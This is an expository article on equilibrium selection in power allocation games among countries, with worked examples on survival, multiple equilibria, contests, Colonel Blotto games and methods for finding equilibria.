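# Equilibrium selection in resource-allocation games between countries

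## The game, and what it means to choose an equilibrium

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with games that have more than one Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A theorist can offer a game's only equilibrium as the prediction, but needs a further reason to expect a particular one when there are several. The reasons game theorists have proposed often support different equilibria.

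The choice of equilibrium matters a lot in games where countries divide limited resources between attack, defence and help to friends, because a country may survive in one equilibrium and not in another. The power allocation game is one such game. Yuke Li, a political scientist, and A. Stephen Morse, an electrical engineer, both then at Yale University, first stated its rules in *Game of Power Allocation on Networks* (2016). In *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025), Zhang, Li and Mei revised how countries rank outcomes and let their power grow or shrink over time.

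The model draws on the realist school of international relations, which treats world politics as a contest for security among countries with no authority above them. Li and Morse took their notion of power from Hans Morgenthau, who included everything a country can mobilise for its security: territory, raw materials, industry, armed forces, population, morale and the quality of its diplomacy. From Kenneth Waltz they took the assumption that a country seeks its own survival first and pursues larger ambitions only after that. A country can allocate power by going to war, but also by stationing troops near a rival or sending arms to an ally, and Li and Morse present the game as a way to understand "everyday politics". Trade, law and international institutions matter in the game only so far as they add to a country's power.

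### Power, support and threat

The game has $n$ countries, each with a fixed amount of power. Any two countries are friends, enemies or unrelated, and these relations are mutual and fixed during play. A country's allocation divides all its power among attacks on enemies, support for friends and a reserve for itself. The amount $x_{ij}$ is the power that country $i$ directs at country $j$, as an attack if $j$ is an enemy or as support if $j$ is a friend, and $x_{ii}$ is country $i$'s reserve. Li and Morse allow any non-negative amounts. Zhang and colleagues allow only whole numbers, reasoning that personnel, military units and equipment do not come in fractions.

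A country's threat is the total power that its enemies direct against it. Its support is its own reserve, plus what it spends attacking enemies, plus what friends give it. The difference between the two is

$$s_i = \underbrace{x_{ii} + \sum_{\text{enemies } j} x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{friends } j} x_{ji}}_{\text{support}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{enemies } j} x_{ji}}_{\text{threat}}$$

The country's safety status is safe if $s_i$ is positive, precarious if it is zero and in danger if it is negative. *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* (Li, Morse and colleagues, 2017) defines survival as being safe or precarious.

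Oddly, the formula counts power used to attack an enemy towards the attacker's own support, unit for unit, just as it counts a reserve. A country lowers its own support only by helping a friend. A country without friends therefore has support equal to its power however it divides that power, so its safety status depends only on what its enemies do. The formula also favours a country with enemies on two sides, because an army attacking in the west counts in full against an invasion from the east.

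*The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. Country 2 has power 9 and two enemies, countries 1 and 3, which have power 5 each and no relation to each other. Suppose countries 1 and 3 use all their power against country 2, which sends 5 units against country 1 and 4 against country 3.

| Country | Support | Threat | Support minus threat | Safety status |
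|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | precarious |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | −1 | in danger |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | safe |

### How countries rank the outcomes

Countries in this game care only about safety statuses, not about how much power they spend or whether they survive by one unit or fifty.

In 2017, Li and colleagues expressed a country's preferences as two axioms. First, a country strictly prefers any outcome in which it survives to any outcome in which it is in danger. Second, it weakly prefers outcome V to outcome U if moving from U to V puts no surviving friend in danger (counting itself as a friend) and makes no enemy safe that was not safe before. The country is therefore indifferent to whether a friend is safe or precarious, and to whether an enemy is precarious or in danger.

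These axioms do not rank every pair of outcomes. Li and Morse (2022), in *Games on signed graphs*, give the example of a country with two enemies. In one outcome only the first enemy is safe, and in the other only the second is. Each outcome is worse than the other in one respect, so the axioms do not rank them. An analyst who wants to rank them has to add something particular to the country, such as which enemy it most wants to see weakened. Li and Morse (2018), in *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*, did this with weights. In their simplest version, a surviving country's payoff is the sum of the weights for each surviving friend and each enemy that is not safe, while a country in danger gets the same low payoff whatever happens to the others.

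Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights with a count. A country still puts its own survival first. Between two outcomes in which it survives, or two in which it is in danger, it prefers the one with the larger total of friends not in danger and enemies not safe. This rule ranks every pair of outcomes, including some that the older axioms leave unranked. Suppose a country has one friend and two enemies. If it protects the friend, both enemies are safe, and the count is 1. If it abandons the friend to danger, it can keep both enemies from being safe, and the count is 2. It therefore abandons the friend under the 2025 rule, whereas the 2017 axioms alone rank neither outcome above the other. Counting a minor friend as heavily as a great power is a strong assumption, but it means the analyst doesn't have to guess at every country's loyalties.

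As one payoff formula that fits their rule, Zhang and colleagues offer

$$u_i = n \cdot \mathbb{1}\{s_i \ge 0\} + \sum_{\text{friends } j} \mathbb{1}\{s_j \ge 0\} + \sum_{\text{enemies } j} \mathbb{1}\{s_j \le 0\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. The first term is worth $n$ because there are only $n-1$ other countries, so nothing that happens to them can make up for the loss of one's own survival.

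In the two-neighbour example above, country 2 is in danger and gets nothing for survival. One of its enemies, country 1, is not safe, so country 2's payoff is 1. Country 1 gets 3 for surviving and 1 because its enemy is not safe. Zhang and colleagues also list every country among its own friends, which adds another 1, for a total of 5. Every surviving country gets this last point and no other country does, so leaving it out changes no ranking. Without it, the payoffs to countries 1, 2 and 3 are (4, 1, 4). Under the 2018 weighted version, by contrast, country 2 would have no reason to care whether it attacked or which neighbour it chose, since it is in danger either way.

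### Pure equilibrium

A pure equilibrium is a set of allocations, one for each country, in which no country can gain by changing only its own. "Pure" means that no country leaves its choice to chance. The allocations in the table form a pure equilibrium. Countries 1 and 3 have the best payoff available to them. Country 2 cannot raise its support above 9, and keeping both neighbours from being safe would take 10 units. Every power allocation game has at least one pure equilibrium, under either preference rule.

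All countries choose simultaneously, and each knows everyone's power, relations and preferences. Simultaneous here means that no country sees another's allocation before committing its own, even if they choose at different times. This fairly describes war plans that governments draw up in secret, and it means the analyst doesn't have to decide who moves first. *The Power Allocation Game on Dynamic Networks* (Li and Morse, 2018) presents a version in which countries allocate power in stages and observe the earlier stages, and the order of the stages can change who ends up safe. In the simultaneous game, countries have no earlier moves from which to work out which equilibrium they are in.

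The game may have several equilibria. In the two-neighbour example, if country 3 sends 4 units against country 2 instead of 5 and keeps 1 in reserve, the threat to country 2 falls to 9, country 2 becomes precarious, and the payoffs are (4, 4, 4). This is also an equilibrium. Country 2's survival therefore depends on country 3's choice, even though country 3 gets 4 either way.

Li and colleagues give a starker example, in which countries 1, 2 and 3 are mutually hostile and have powers 8, 6 and 4. Each of them, even the weakest, is the sole survivor in some equilibrium. Country 3 survives alone, for example, when countries 1 and 2 use all their power against each other and country 3 sends 3 units against country 1 and 1 unit against country 2. Country 1 then has support of 8 against a threat of 9, and country 2 has support of 6 against a threat of 9. Either of them could redirect enough power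 to defeat country 3, but the other would then become safe, so it would gain nothing by switching.

In an equilibrium, no country would change its allocation given what the others have allocated. If all three countries expect the weakest to come out on top, their best replies confirm that expectation, and the same is true if they expect the strongest to. The equilibrium condition rules out expectations that the countries' best replies would contradict, but it gives no basis for choosing among several sets of expectations that those replies would confirm.

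### What a selection criterion has to deliver

Li and Morse ask whether countries have "justifiable grounds" for playing one equilibrium, or one group of equilibria, exclusively. A selection criterion is a rule that takes the description of a game and returns a smaller set of equilibria, together with a reason why the countries would end up there. The rule is useless without that reason, because an analyst could number the equilibria and always pick the first, but this would give no country a reason to play it.

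The rule only has to choose an outcome class, meaning all the equilibria that lead to the same safety statuses, country by country. It does not have to choose exact allocations, because infinitely many of them can lead to the same statuses. Li and colleagues argue that the statuses are the interesting part because they show which countries survive.

A selection rule cannot always pick a single outcome. Countries 1 and 3 in the two-neighbour example are alike in every respect, so the equilibrium in which country 1 is precarious and country 3 is safe has a mirror image in which they trade places. A rule that uses only powers, relations and payoffs cannot select one over the other. It can only return both or give them equal probability. Li and colleagues hold that prediction has to be probabilistic whenever a game has several outcome classes.

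Li and Morse also point out a technical obstacle to using most existing criteria, which assume either a finite list of strategies or payoffs that change smoothly. Their game has infinitely many strategies, and a country's payoff jumps when threat overtakes support. The objection is much weaker for the 2025 version, where power comes in whole numbers and the list of allocations is therefore finite.

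### Prediction, advice and the comparison of policies

People want to select equilibria for different purposes, and a criterion that serves one of them may be useless for another.

The most obvious purpose of choosing an equilibrium is prediction. Li and colleagues applied the game to the North Korean crisis of 2017–2018, with the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and North Korea as players, to estimate how likely each was to survive under different patterns of friendship and enmity. A criterion for prediction has to match what countries do, even when they act unwisely. It can give a probability as its answer, and historical evidence can show that answer to be wrong.

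Advice to a single country is harder, because the adviser controls only one allocation and an equilibrium consists of every country's. Li and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by asking whether countries can always manage to "select" the equilibria in which they survive. Country 2 in the two-neighbour example cannot. Its support is 9 whatever it does, and it survives only if its neighbours together send no more than 9 units against it. Advice about its allocation cannot save it, though advice about how to influence country 3 might. Where a country's own allocation does affect its survival, as it can for a country with friends to help, the adviser must also consider how badly the country fares if it plays its part in one equilibrium while the others play theirs in another.

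The third purpose is to compare policies, which means comparing the game with a policy to the game without it. Suppose country 2 could buy one more unit of power. With 10 units, it matches the most that its neighbours can send, so it survives in every equilibrium. It can also keep both neighbours from being safe, so its payoff is 5. Whether the unit is worth the price depends on which equilibrium the countries would have played without it. If they would have played the one with payoffs (4, 1, 4), the extra unit lets country 2 survive. If they would have played the one with payoffs (4, 4, 4), country 2 would have survived anyway, and the extra unit only lets it keep a second neighbour from being safe.

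An analyst without a selection criterion can still make comparisons that hold across all equilibria. Li and Morse did this when they studied what happens to a country that gains friends. Their theorem covers only a country that already survives in every equilibrium of the original game, a restriction they attribute to the multiplicity of equilibria. It excludes countries like country 2, which survive in some equilibria but not others, and a new friend could matter most to these countries. To draw conclusions about them, the analyst has to select among equilibria, using the same criterion in both games. Otherwise it is easy to make a policy look better than it is by comparing the worst equilibrium without it to the best equilibrium with it.

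## Why limited power and threat thresholds produce several equilibria

In the two-neighbour example, country 2 has power 9 and its enemies, countries 1 and 3, have 5 each. The example is small enough to list every pure equilibrium by hand. Amounts are whole numbers, and payoffs are those of Zhang and colleagues, again without the extra point for counting oneself as a friend.

No country here has a friend, so each country's support equals its power whatever it does. Country 1 is safe if country 2 sends fewer than 5 units against it, precarious at exactly 5 and in danger above 5. The same thresholds apply to country 3. Country 2 is safe if its neighbours together send fewer than 9 units, precarious at 9 and in danger at 10. Holding down an enemy means keeping it from being safe.

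Country 2 gets 3 points for surviving, which it cannot control, and 1 point for each neighbour it holds down. Holding down one neighbour takes 5 units, and holding down both takes 10, which is more than it has. Its best replies are therefore all the allocations that send at least 5 units against one neighbour, whatever the neighbours do.

Countries 1 and 3 each get 3 points for surviving, which depends only on country 2, and 1 point if country 2 is not safe. Country 1 can make country 2 unsafe only if country 3 sends at least 4 units, because country 1 has only 5 of its own. So the neighbours are in equilibrium if they each send 3 units or fewer ("holding back") or if together they send at least 9 ("joint pressure"). If country 2 sends exactly 5 units against its target, the payoffs are as follows.

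| What countries 1 and 3 send against country 2 | Country 2's safety status | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Payoff to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back: 3 or fewer each | safe | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Joint pressure of exactly 9 | precarious | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Joint pressure of 10 | in danger | 4 | 1 | 4 |

To check the first row, suppose each neighbour sends 3 units. If country 1 adds its remaining 2 units, the threat to country 2 rises from 6 to 8. Country 2 is still safe and country 1 still gets 3. The same goes for country 3, and country 2 already has the most it can get.

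In the second row, suppose country 1 sends 4 units and country 3 sends 5. If either withdraws a unit, country 2 becomes safe and the neighbour that withdrew loses a point. Adding a fifth unit would not help country 1, because a country gets no more for an enemy in danger than for a precarious one. In the third row, either neighbour could withdraw one unit without gaining or losing anything.

Other combinations are not equilibria. For example, if country 1 sends 5 units and country 3 sends none, country 3 can gain a point by sending 4.

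Country 2 may also send more than 5 units against its target, which endangers the target and takes 3 points from it. If the target is country 1, the rows become (0, 4, 3), (1, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 4), which are also equilibria. Country 2 has at most 4 units to spare, too few to restrain country 3, so it loses nothing by sending them against country 1, and country 1 cannot prevent this.

Country 2 has 30 best replies among its 55 possible allocations. Countries 1 and 3 have 36 possible pairs of attacks. They hold back in 16 of these and apply joint pressure in 3. Combining these 19 pairs with the 30 best replies gives 570 equilibria among 1,980 possible combinations. Each country, not just country 2, survives in some of these equilibria but not in others.

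Zhang and colleagues proved that every power allocation game has an equilibrium in which no country is in danger. Any country that is in danger in one equilibrium therefore survives in another, so its survival depends on which equilibrium the countries play. In their six-country example, every country survives in one equilibrium, but two are in danger in another.

### Too little power for two targets

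There are several equilibria partly because country 2 is one unit short of what it needs to suppress both neighbours. Each target is worth one point, so country 2 is indifferent between them, which is why the equilibria come in mirror-image pairs.

Li and colleagues attributed the example's multiple equilibria largely to this indifference. If country 2 always preferred to hold down country 3, the equilibria with country 1 as the target would disappear, but more than one outcome class would remain. The neighbours could still either hold back or apply joint pressure, and country 2 could still send 5 units against country 3 or more than 5. Li and colleagues argued that a preference for either target would leave only one outcome class, but they considered only the equilibria with joint pressure.

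The same shortage of power appears in the procedure that Li and Morse used to prove that a pure equilibrium exists. They take the pairs of enemies one at a time, in any order. The two countries in a pair allocate equal amounts against each other, using all the power that the one with less has left. Whatever a country has left at the end goes into its reserve. In the two-neighbour example, an analyst who starts with countries 1 and 2 has each allocate 5 units against the other. Country 2 then has 4 units left to use against country 3, which allocates 4 in return and keeps 1 in reserve. Country 1 ends up precarious and country 3 safe. If the analyst starts with countries 2 and 3 instead, country 3 ends up precarious and country 1 safe.

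Li and Morse conclude that a game with $q$ pairs of enemies has at least $q!$ equilibria, one for each ordering of the pairs. This overstates the number because different orderings can lead to the same allocations. They always do when no two pairs share a country.

Giving country 2 more power removes its indifference, but the equilibrium is still not unique. With 10 units, country 2 suppresses both neighbours, but they can still each send 5 units against it, which makes it precarious, or each send 4 or fewer, which leaves it safe.

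### A threshold that takes two countries to reach

The choice between holding back and joint pressure arises for a different reason. Countries 1 and 3 both do better under joint pressure, but neither can achieve it alone. If one expects the other to send 3 units or fewer, it has no reason to send more itself.

The numbers 9 and 5 are not special. If the neighbours have power $p$ each and country 2 has power $P$, the difficulty arises whenever $P$ is greater than $p$ but no greater than $2p$. One neighbour is then too weak to hold down country 2, but two can do it together. Holding back is an equilibrium as long as each sends less than $P-p$. With $p=5$, the pairs of attacks that can be part of an equilibrium change with country 2's power like this:

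| Country 2's power | Most that each neighbour can send while holding back | Pairs that hold back | Pairs that apply joint pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

If country 2 has power 6, its neighbours fail to coordinate only if both do nothing. If it has power 10, joint pressure works only if both neighbours commit everything. Below 6, either neighbour can hold down country 2 by itself, so holding back is no longer an equilibrium. Above 10, the neighbours cannot hold it down even together.

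In a game without friends, a country that changes its allocation affects only its enemies' safety. It gains a point for each enemy that stops being safe and loses a point for each that becomes safe, so its net gain equals the change in the total number of countries that are not safe. Game theorists call a number with this property a potential. The pure equilibria are the combinations of allocations at which no country can raise the potential by acting alone. Under joint pressure the potential is 2, because country 2 and its target are both not safe. Under holding back it is 1, and both neighbours would have to change their allocations at the same time to raise it to 2.

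This also explains why a game without friends must have a pure equilibrium. If countries take turns making improvements, each improvement raises the potential by at least one. The potential cannot exceed the number of countries, so the improvements must stop. When countries have friends, the potential no longer works, because helping a friend lowers the helper's own support and earns it points for the friend's survival instead of a defeat. Zhang and colleagues prove that case with a related count, the number of countries with nothing left in reserve, which rises by at least one at each step of their construction.

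### Allocations that tie

Country 2 has 55 possible allocations but only four possible payoffs (0, 1, 3 and 4), so many of its allocations must give the same payoff. Payoffs change only at the thresholds between safety statuses, so a country can move units around without changing its payoff as long as it crosses no threshold.

Two features of the rules add to the ties. Without friends, a country's own allocation never affects its own survival, so the country lacks what would normally be its strongest reason to choose one allocation over another. Unused power is worth nothing, so a country saves nothing by sending 5 units instead of 9.

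Suppose instead that a country loses 0.1 points for each unit it sends to attack. Country 2 would then send exactly 5 units against its target and keep the rest. Neighbours that hold back would send nothing. Joint pressure of 10 would no longer be an equilibrium, because either neighbour could gain 0.1 points by withdrawing a unit. Only six of the 570 equilibria would remain. In two of them, one for each target, the neighbours hold back. In the other four, joint pressure is exactly 9, and these differ in the target and in which neighbour sends the fifth unit.

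All three countries survive in all six. Every equilibrium of the example that puts a country in danger therefore depends on a tie, which is a reason to be careful about using the example to predict a country's downfall. A small cost of fighting seems realistic, since troops at the front cost more than troops in barracks. But this cost does not determine whether the neighbours hold back or apply joint pressure.

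### Smooth contests, where there is often one equilibrium

Economists usually model arming as a contest, in which more effort gives a larger share of a prize, or a better chance of winning it, but no threshold separates success from failure. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, analyse the standard version, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two contestants compete for a prize worth 1. If they make efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first contestant's payoff is

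$$u_1 = \frac{a_1}{a_1+a_2} - a_1$$

and the second's has the same form. A little more effort from the first contestant raises its share at the rate $a_2/(a_1+a_2)^2$ and costs 1 per unit. Benefit and cost balance for both contestants only when each makes an effort of 1/4. Effort is costly, so neither has a spare unit that it could place anywhere without loss.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove a much more general result. In any two-player contest whose shares always add up to the whole prize, a strict pure equilibrium is the only equilibrium, even when contestants can randomise. (An equilibrium is strict if each contestant would lose by changing its choice alone.) At any other pair of efforts, the total the contestants would gain if each switched alone to its equilibrium effort equals the total they would lose if each left the equilibrium alone for its effort in that pair. The totals are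 equal because any share one contestant gains, the other loses. (If they value the prize differently, the sums need weights.) Since the equilibrium is strict, the total is positive, so at least one contestant would gain by switching, and the other pair cannot be an equilibrium.

A large number of countries also does not restore multiple equilibria by itself. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) extends a result by Franke and Öztürk and shows that, under its assumptions about payoffs, contests on a fixed network of rivals have exactly one pure equilibrium. The players in these contests must divide their efforts among several rivals, as countries do in the power allocation game.

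Several equilibria can return, though, when a decision needs two countries. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) models two countries that arm to win a disputed resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and fighting destroys a fifth of it. If the countries can only fight, the contest has one equilibrium, in which each spends 20 on arms and expects a payoff of 20.

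Caro-Burnett and colleagues then add a stage in which the countries see each other's arms and may settle, dividing the whole resource in proportion to arms. Settlement requires both to agree. If one refuses, the other gains nothing by agreeing, so mutual refusal is an equilibrium of this stage, and so is mutual agreement. What the countries spend on arms now depends on what they expect to happen afterwards:

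- If they expect to fight whatever happens, each arms with 20 and gets 20.
- If they expect to settle whatever happens, each arms with 25 and gets 25.
- If they expect to settle only when neither has armed beyond 5, each arms with 5 and gets 45.

The third of these is an equilibrium because a country that breaks the limit has to fight. Its best choice would then be to arm with 15 against its rival's 5. It could expect three quarters of the 80 that survives the fighting, or 60. Subtracting the 15 it used for arms leaves 45, no more than it would have had by keeping to the limit. When fighting destroys at least half of the resource, the expectation that a violation leads to a fight can also support complete disarmament. The need for two signatures plays the same role here as the threshold of 9 units in the two-neighbour example.

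### Winner-take-all games, where there is often none

Contests also lose their pure equilibrium if a small advantage in effort becomes too decisive. In a version of the Tullock contest, the first contestant's share of the prize is $a_1^r/(a_1^r+a_2^r)$, so a higher $r$ gives more of the prize to whoever makes the larger effort. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that each contestant makes an effort of $r/4$ for values of $r$ up to 2. At $r = 2$, the contestants' combined effort equals the value of the prize, and above 2 there is no pure equilibrium.

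The limit on $r$ can be lower when there are several battles. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) considers two contestants whose prizes depend on how many battles they win. A pure equilibrium is guaranteed for all prize schedules and costs only if $r$ is at most 1/2 with three battles, or at most 1/3 with five. With up to six battles, the equilibrium is still unique, but a contestant may have to randomise between two levels of effort.

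The extreme case is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two sides divide fixed forces among several fronts, and the side with the larger force on a front takes all of its value. Suppose one side has 9 units and the other has 5, with two equally valuable fronts. If the stronger side knows how the weaker side has divided its 5 units, it can outnumber it on both fronts. If the weaker side knows how the stronger side has divided its 9, it can send all 5 to the front where the stronger side has 4 or fewer and win there. Whatever the two allocations are, one side wants to change, so there is no pure equilibrium. *Generalized Colonel Blotto Game* (Ferdowsi, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition for divisible forces: there is no pure equilibrium when one side is stronger by a factor smaller than the number of fronts.

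Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that the sides in a Blotto game generally have to randomise because an opponent who anticipates a fixed allocation can exploit it. In the two-neighbour example, by contrast, country 2 could announce its attack on country 1 in advance and lose nothing, because country 1's support is 5 however it prepares.

The rule for ties also matters. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) studies winner-take-all games with many players who may value the fronts differently. If every player who ties for the largest force on a front receives its full value, a pure equilibrium always exists and a computer can find one quickly. When there are enough units to cover every front, the player with the most units places one on every front except one and puts the rest there. Any other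 player can win a front by matching the amount on it, which doesn't reduce what the first player receives, so each of the others only has to choose which fronts to match.

If tied players split the value instead, a match reduces the price-setter's payoff and the argument no longer holds. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove that under this rule, with as few as five players, finding even an approximate equilibrium when players can randomise belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

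The precarious status in the power allocation game resembles the generous rule for ties. It gives both sides full credit, counting as survival for the country and as success for its enemies. Joint pressure of exactly 9 can therefore give all three countries 4 points. If precarious countries counted as casualties, country 2 would get 1 point under pressure of 9, as it does under pressure of 10. The game would still have pure equilibria, because the number of countries that are not safe would still be a potential function.

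### Zero-sum games, where the choice does not matter

A game can have many equilibria without posing a selection problem. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, explains that in the two-player Blotto game, a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so if each player picks its strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is an equilibrium too. Both properties hold for all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

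Both properties hold because an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy keeps the player from getting more. A player can therefore choose any of its equilibrium strategies without guessing which one the opponent will choose.

The simplest example of a game with several equilibria is a lopsided Blotto game. Suppose one side has 12 units, the other has 5, and there are two fronts. The stronger side wins both by placing 6 units on each. The weaker side can divide its 5 units in six ways, and each is part of an equilibrium. It loses both fronts in all six, so nobody needs to know which it will choose to predict the outcome.

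The power allocation game lacks this protection even with only two players. If two enemies have powers 5 and 3, the stronger country can hold down the weaker one by sending 3, 4 or 5 units, and is indifferent among the three. The weaker country survives an attack of 3 units but not one of 4 or 5. The stronger country gains nothing from the weaker one's loss, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. If both countries have power 5, the only equilibrium is for each to send everything, which leaves both precarious.

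In the two-neighbour example, the payoffs in the three rows of the first table add up to 10, 12 and 9, so the total payoff varies. The equilibria are also not interchangeable. Suppose country 1 expects both neighbours to hold back and sends nothing, while country 3 expects joint pressure and sends 5 units. Each allocation belongs to some equilibrium, and country 2 is safe, but the combination is not an equilibrium because country 1 could have gained a point by sending 4.

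## How to find the equilibria and group them by outcome

The equilibria in the two-neighbour example were easy to list by hand because only country 2 had to choose between targets. In larger games an analyst needs a procedure. Constructing one equilibrium takes a few steps, but finding all of them soon becomes hard even for a computer. Payoffs are again those of Zhang and colleagues, without the point for oneself, and amounts are whole numbers unless stated otherwise.

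### Building one equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium always exists by constructing one. During the construction, friends send each other nothing, and any two enemies send each other equal amounts. Each country therefore sends as much as it receives, so its support exceeds its threat by exactly its reserve. A country with a reserve is safe, a country without one is precarious, and no country is in danger.

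1. Every country starts with all its power in reserve.
2. If two enemies both have reserves, pick one of them and rearrange its attacks. The price of holding down an enemy is that enemy's reserve plus whatever it already sends against the country. The country pays for its cheapest enemies first and sends any remainder against the next cheapest. If it can pay for all of them, it keeps the rest in reserve. Each enemy adjusts its own attack to match. Repeat until no two enemies both have reserves.
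3. Look for a country with an empty reserve that could hold down more enemies if it rearranged its attacks in the same way. If there is one, rearrange them and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

The procedure must stop because each rearrangement raises the number of countries with empty reserves by at least one. In step 2, a country with enough resources to empty all its enemies' reserves does so, including at least one that was not empty before. A country without enough resources empties its own reserve, and because it starts with the enemies that require the least, at least as many of its enemies have empty reserves as before. Step 3 applies only when it would raise the number. With $n$ countries there can be at most $n$ rearrangements.

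The result is an equilibrium. If a country still has a reserve, none of its enemies do, so all its enemies are precarious, all its friends survive, and it can do no better. A country with an empty reserve cannot hold down more enemies, because otherwise step 3 would have continued.

Step 3 is needed because of the 2025 preference rule. Suppose a country with power 6 has three enemies with powers 6, 3 and 3, and those three are not enemies of one another. The older procedure of Li and Morse, which matches each pair of enemies once, may match the country with its strongest enemy and stop. That result is an equilibrium under their axioms but not under the 2025 counting rule, because the country would rather hold down the two weaker enemies.

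Zhang and colleagues present the rearrangement as a proof device, not a description of how countries behave. When one country rearranges its attacks, its enemies change theirs in the same step, which no country could make happen alone.

### Testing every outcome class

To find all the equilibria, Li and colleagues start from the outcomes. Each country can be safe, precarious or in danger, so $n$ countries have at most $3^n$ outcome classes, or 27 for three countries and 729 for six. For each class they write down three kinds of condition:

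- Budget: no amount is negative, and each country's amounts add up to its power.
- Status: each country's support is above, equal to or below its threat, as the class requires.
- Best response: no country can reach an outcome it prefers by changing only its own allocation.

The allocations that meet all the conditions are the equilibria in that class. If there are none, the analyst crosses the class off.

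Li and colleagues treat power as divisible, so the possible allocations form a continuous space. It has one dimension for each amount that one country can send another, or six for three mutual enemies. Each budget or status condition is a linear equation or inequality, which restricts the allocations to a flat surface or to one side of it. Together, such conditions define a convex polytope, a region with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Li and colleagues conclude that every outcome class is a convex polytope. They wanted to calculate a country's chance of survival from the volume of each class.

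Some allocations in a class can meet the best-response condition while others fail it, but their proof treats the condition as one that a whole class meets or fails. Suppose countries A, B, C, D and E form a chain in which each is an enemy of the next, with powers 8, 5, 4, 5 and 2. C sends all its power against B. B sends 4 units against C, and D sends 2 against E. The other allocations vary as follows.

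| A sends against B | E sends against D | Can C hold down both B and D? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | No, D alone would take 5 units | yes |
| 2 | 2 | No, they would take 3 units each | yes |
| 5 | 1 | Yes, B takes none and D takes 4 | no |

The third row is halfway between the other two, and every country has the same safety status in all three. The class therefore has a gap and is not convex. It is a union of convex pieces, but the analyst has to find them and cannot reject a class after testing only one allocation from it.

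Any class with a precarious country has zero volume, because a precarious country's support must equal its threat exactly, which removes a dimension. A calculation based on volume would therefore give no weight to an outcome in which every country is precarious, even though all of them may like it best.

### Checking a published list

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with the two-neighbour example, and their printed version contains a misprint and an omission.

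The powers of countries 1, 2 and 3 are misprinted as 5, 5 and 9. They should be 5, 9 and 5, because country 2 has two enemies and the inequalities let its attacks on them total up to 9, while limiting each neighbour's attack to 5. The printed numbers would give a different game, in which country 3 could overpower country 2 by itself.

More importantly, Li and colleagues leave out the equilibria in which countries 1 and 3 hold back, such as those in which each sends 3 units. They list two classes, one for each target that country 2 might choose, and both require countries 1 and 3 to send at least 9 units between them. In this example, they assume that country 2 would rather hold down country 3 than country 1, but holding back is still an equilibrium as long as country 2 targets country 3.

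Their inequalities also group together outcomes that their definition of a class separates. Country 2 is precarious at exactly 9 units and in danger at 10. Under the 2025 payoffs, the example has 12 outcome classes, because either neighbour may be the target, the target may be precarious or in danger, and country 2 may have any of the three statuses.

A computer can catch such errors in a small game by testing every combination of whole-number allocations.

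### Three mutual enemies

The three-enemies example, with powers 8, 6 and 4, has 18,900 combinations. No country has a friend, so each country's support always equals its power, and only the threats vary.

In one equilibrium, countries 1 and 2 each send 5 units against the other, countries 1 and 3 each send 3, and countries 2 and 3 each send 1. The threats to countries 1, 2 and 3 are $5+3=8$, $5+1=6$ and $3+1=4$, so every country is precarious. Each gets its best possible outcome, because it survives and neither of its enemies is safe.

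In another, country 1 sends 4 units against each enemy, country 2 sends 3 against each, and country 3 sends 1 against country 1 and 3 against country 2. The threats to countries 1, 2 and 3 are now 4, 7 and 7, so country 1 is safe and the others are in danger. Country 1 has its best available outcome. If either country 2 sent all 6 of its units against country 1 or country 3 sent all 4, the threat to country 1 would be 7, one too few. Countries 2 and 3 already keep each other in danger, so neither can gain.

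Li and colleagues found four outcome classes in this game: one in which all countries are precarious, and one for each country as the sole survivor. They said there were at least four, and under the 2025 payoffs there are 15.

| Safe countries | Status of the others | Classes | Example: what 1 sends to 2 and 3; 2 to 1 and 3; 3 to 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all precarious | 1 | 5, 3; 5, 1; 3, 1 |
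| 1 | each precarious or in danger | 4 | 4, 4; 3, 3; 1, 3 |
| 2 | each precarious or in danger | 4 | 4, 4; 4, 0; 4, 0 |
| 3 | each precarious or in danger | 4 | 6, 2; 6, 0; 3, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | precarious or in danger | 2 | 0, 4; 0, 0; 0, 0 |

Two arguments eliminate the other 12 classes. Each attack adds to one country's threat and comes out of another's power, so the three differences between support and threat always add up to the countries' total reserves, which cannot be negative. If no country is safe, all three must therefore be precarious, which excludes seven classes. In the other five, country 3 and at least one other country are safe, so either country 1 or country 2 has two safe enemies and could gain a point by sending 4 units against country 3.

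The last row of the table is perhaps the least expected. Country 1 sends 4 units against country 3, and the other countries keep all their units in reserve. Country 2 gets its point for country 3's weakness without doing anything, and it can't threaten country 1 with only 6 units.

The all-precarious class contains three whole-number allocations. The first is in the table. In the second, country 1 sends 4 and 4, country 2 sends 6 and 0, and country 3 sends 2 and 2. In the third, they send 6 and 2, 4 and 2, and 4 and 0, respectively. Enemies match each other's attacks only in the allocation in the table, although Li and colleagues state that they always do so in this class.

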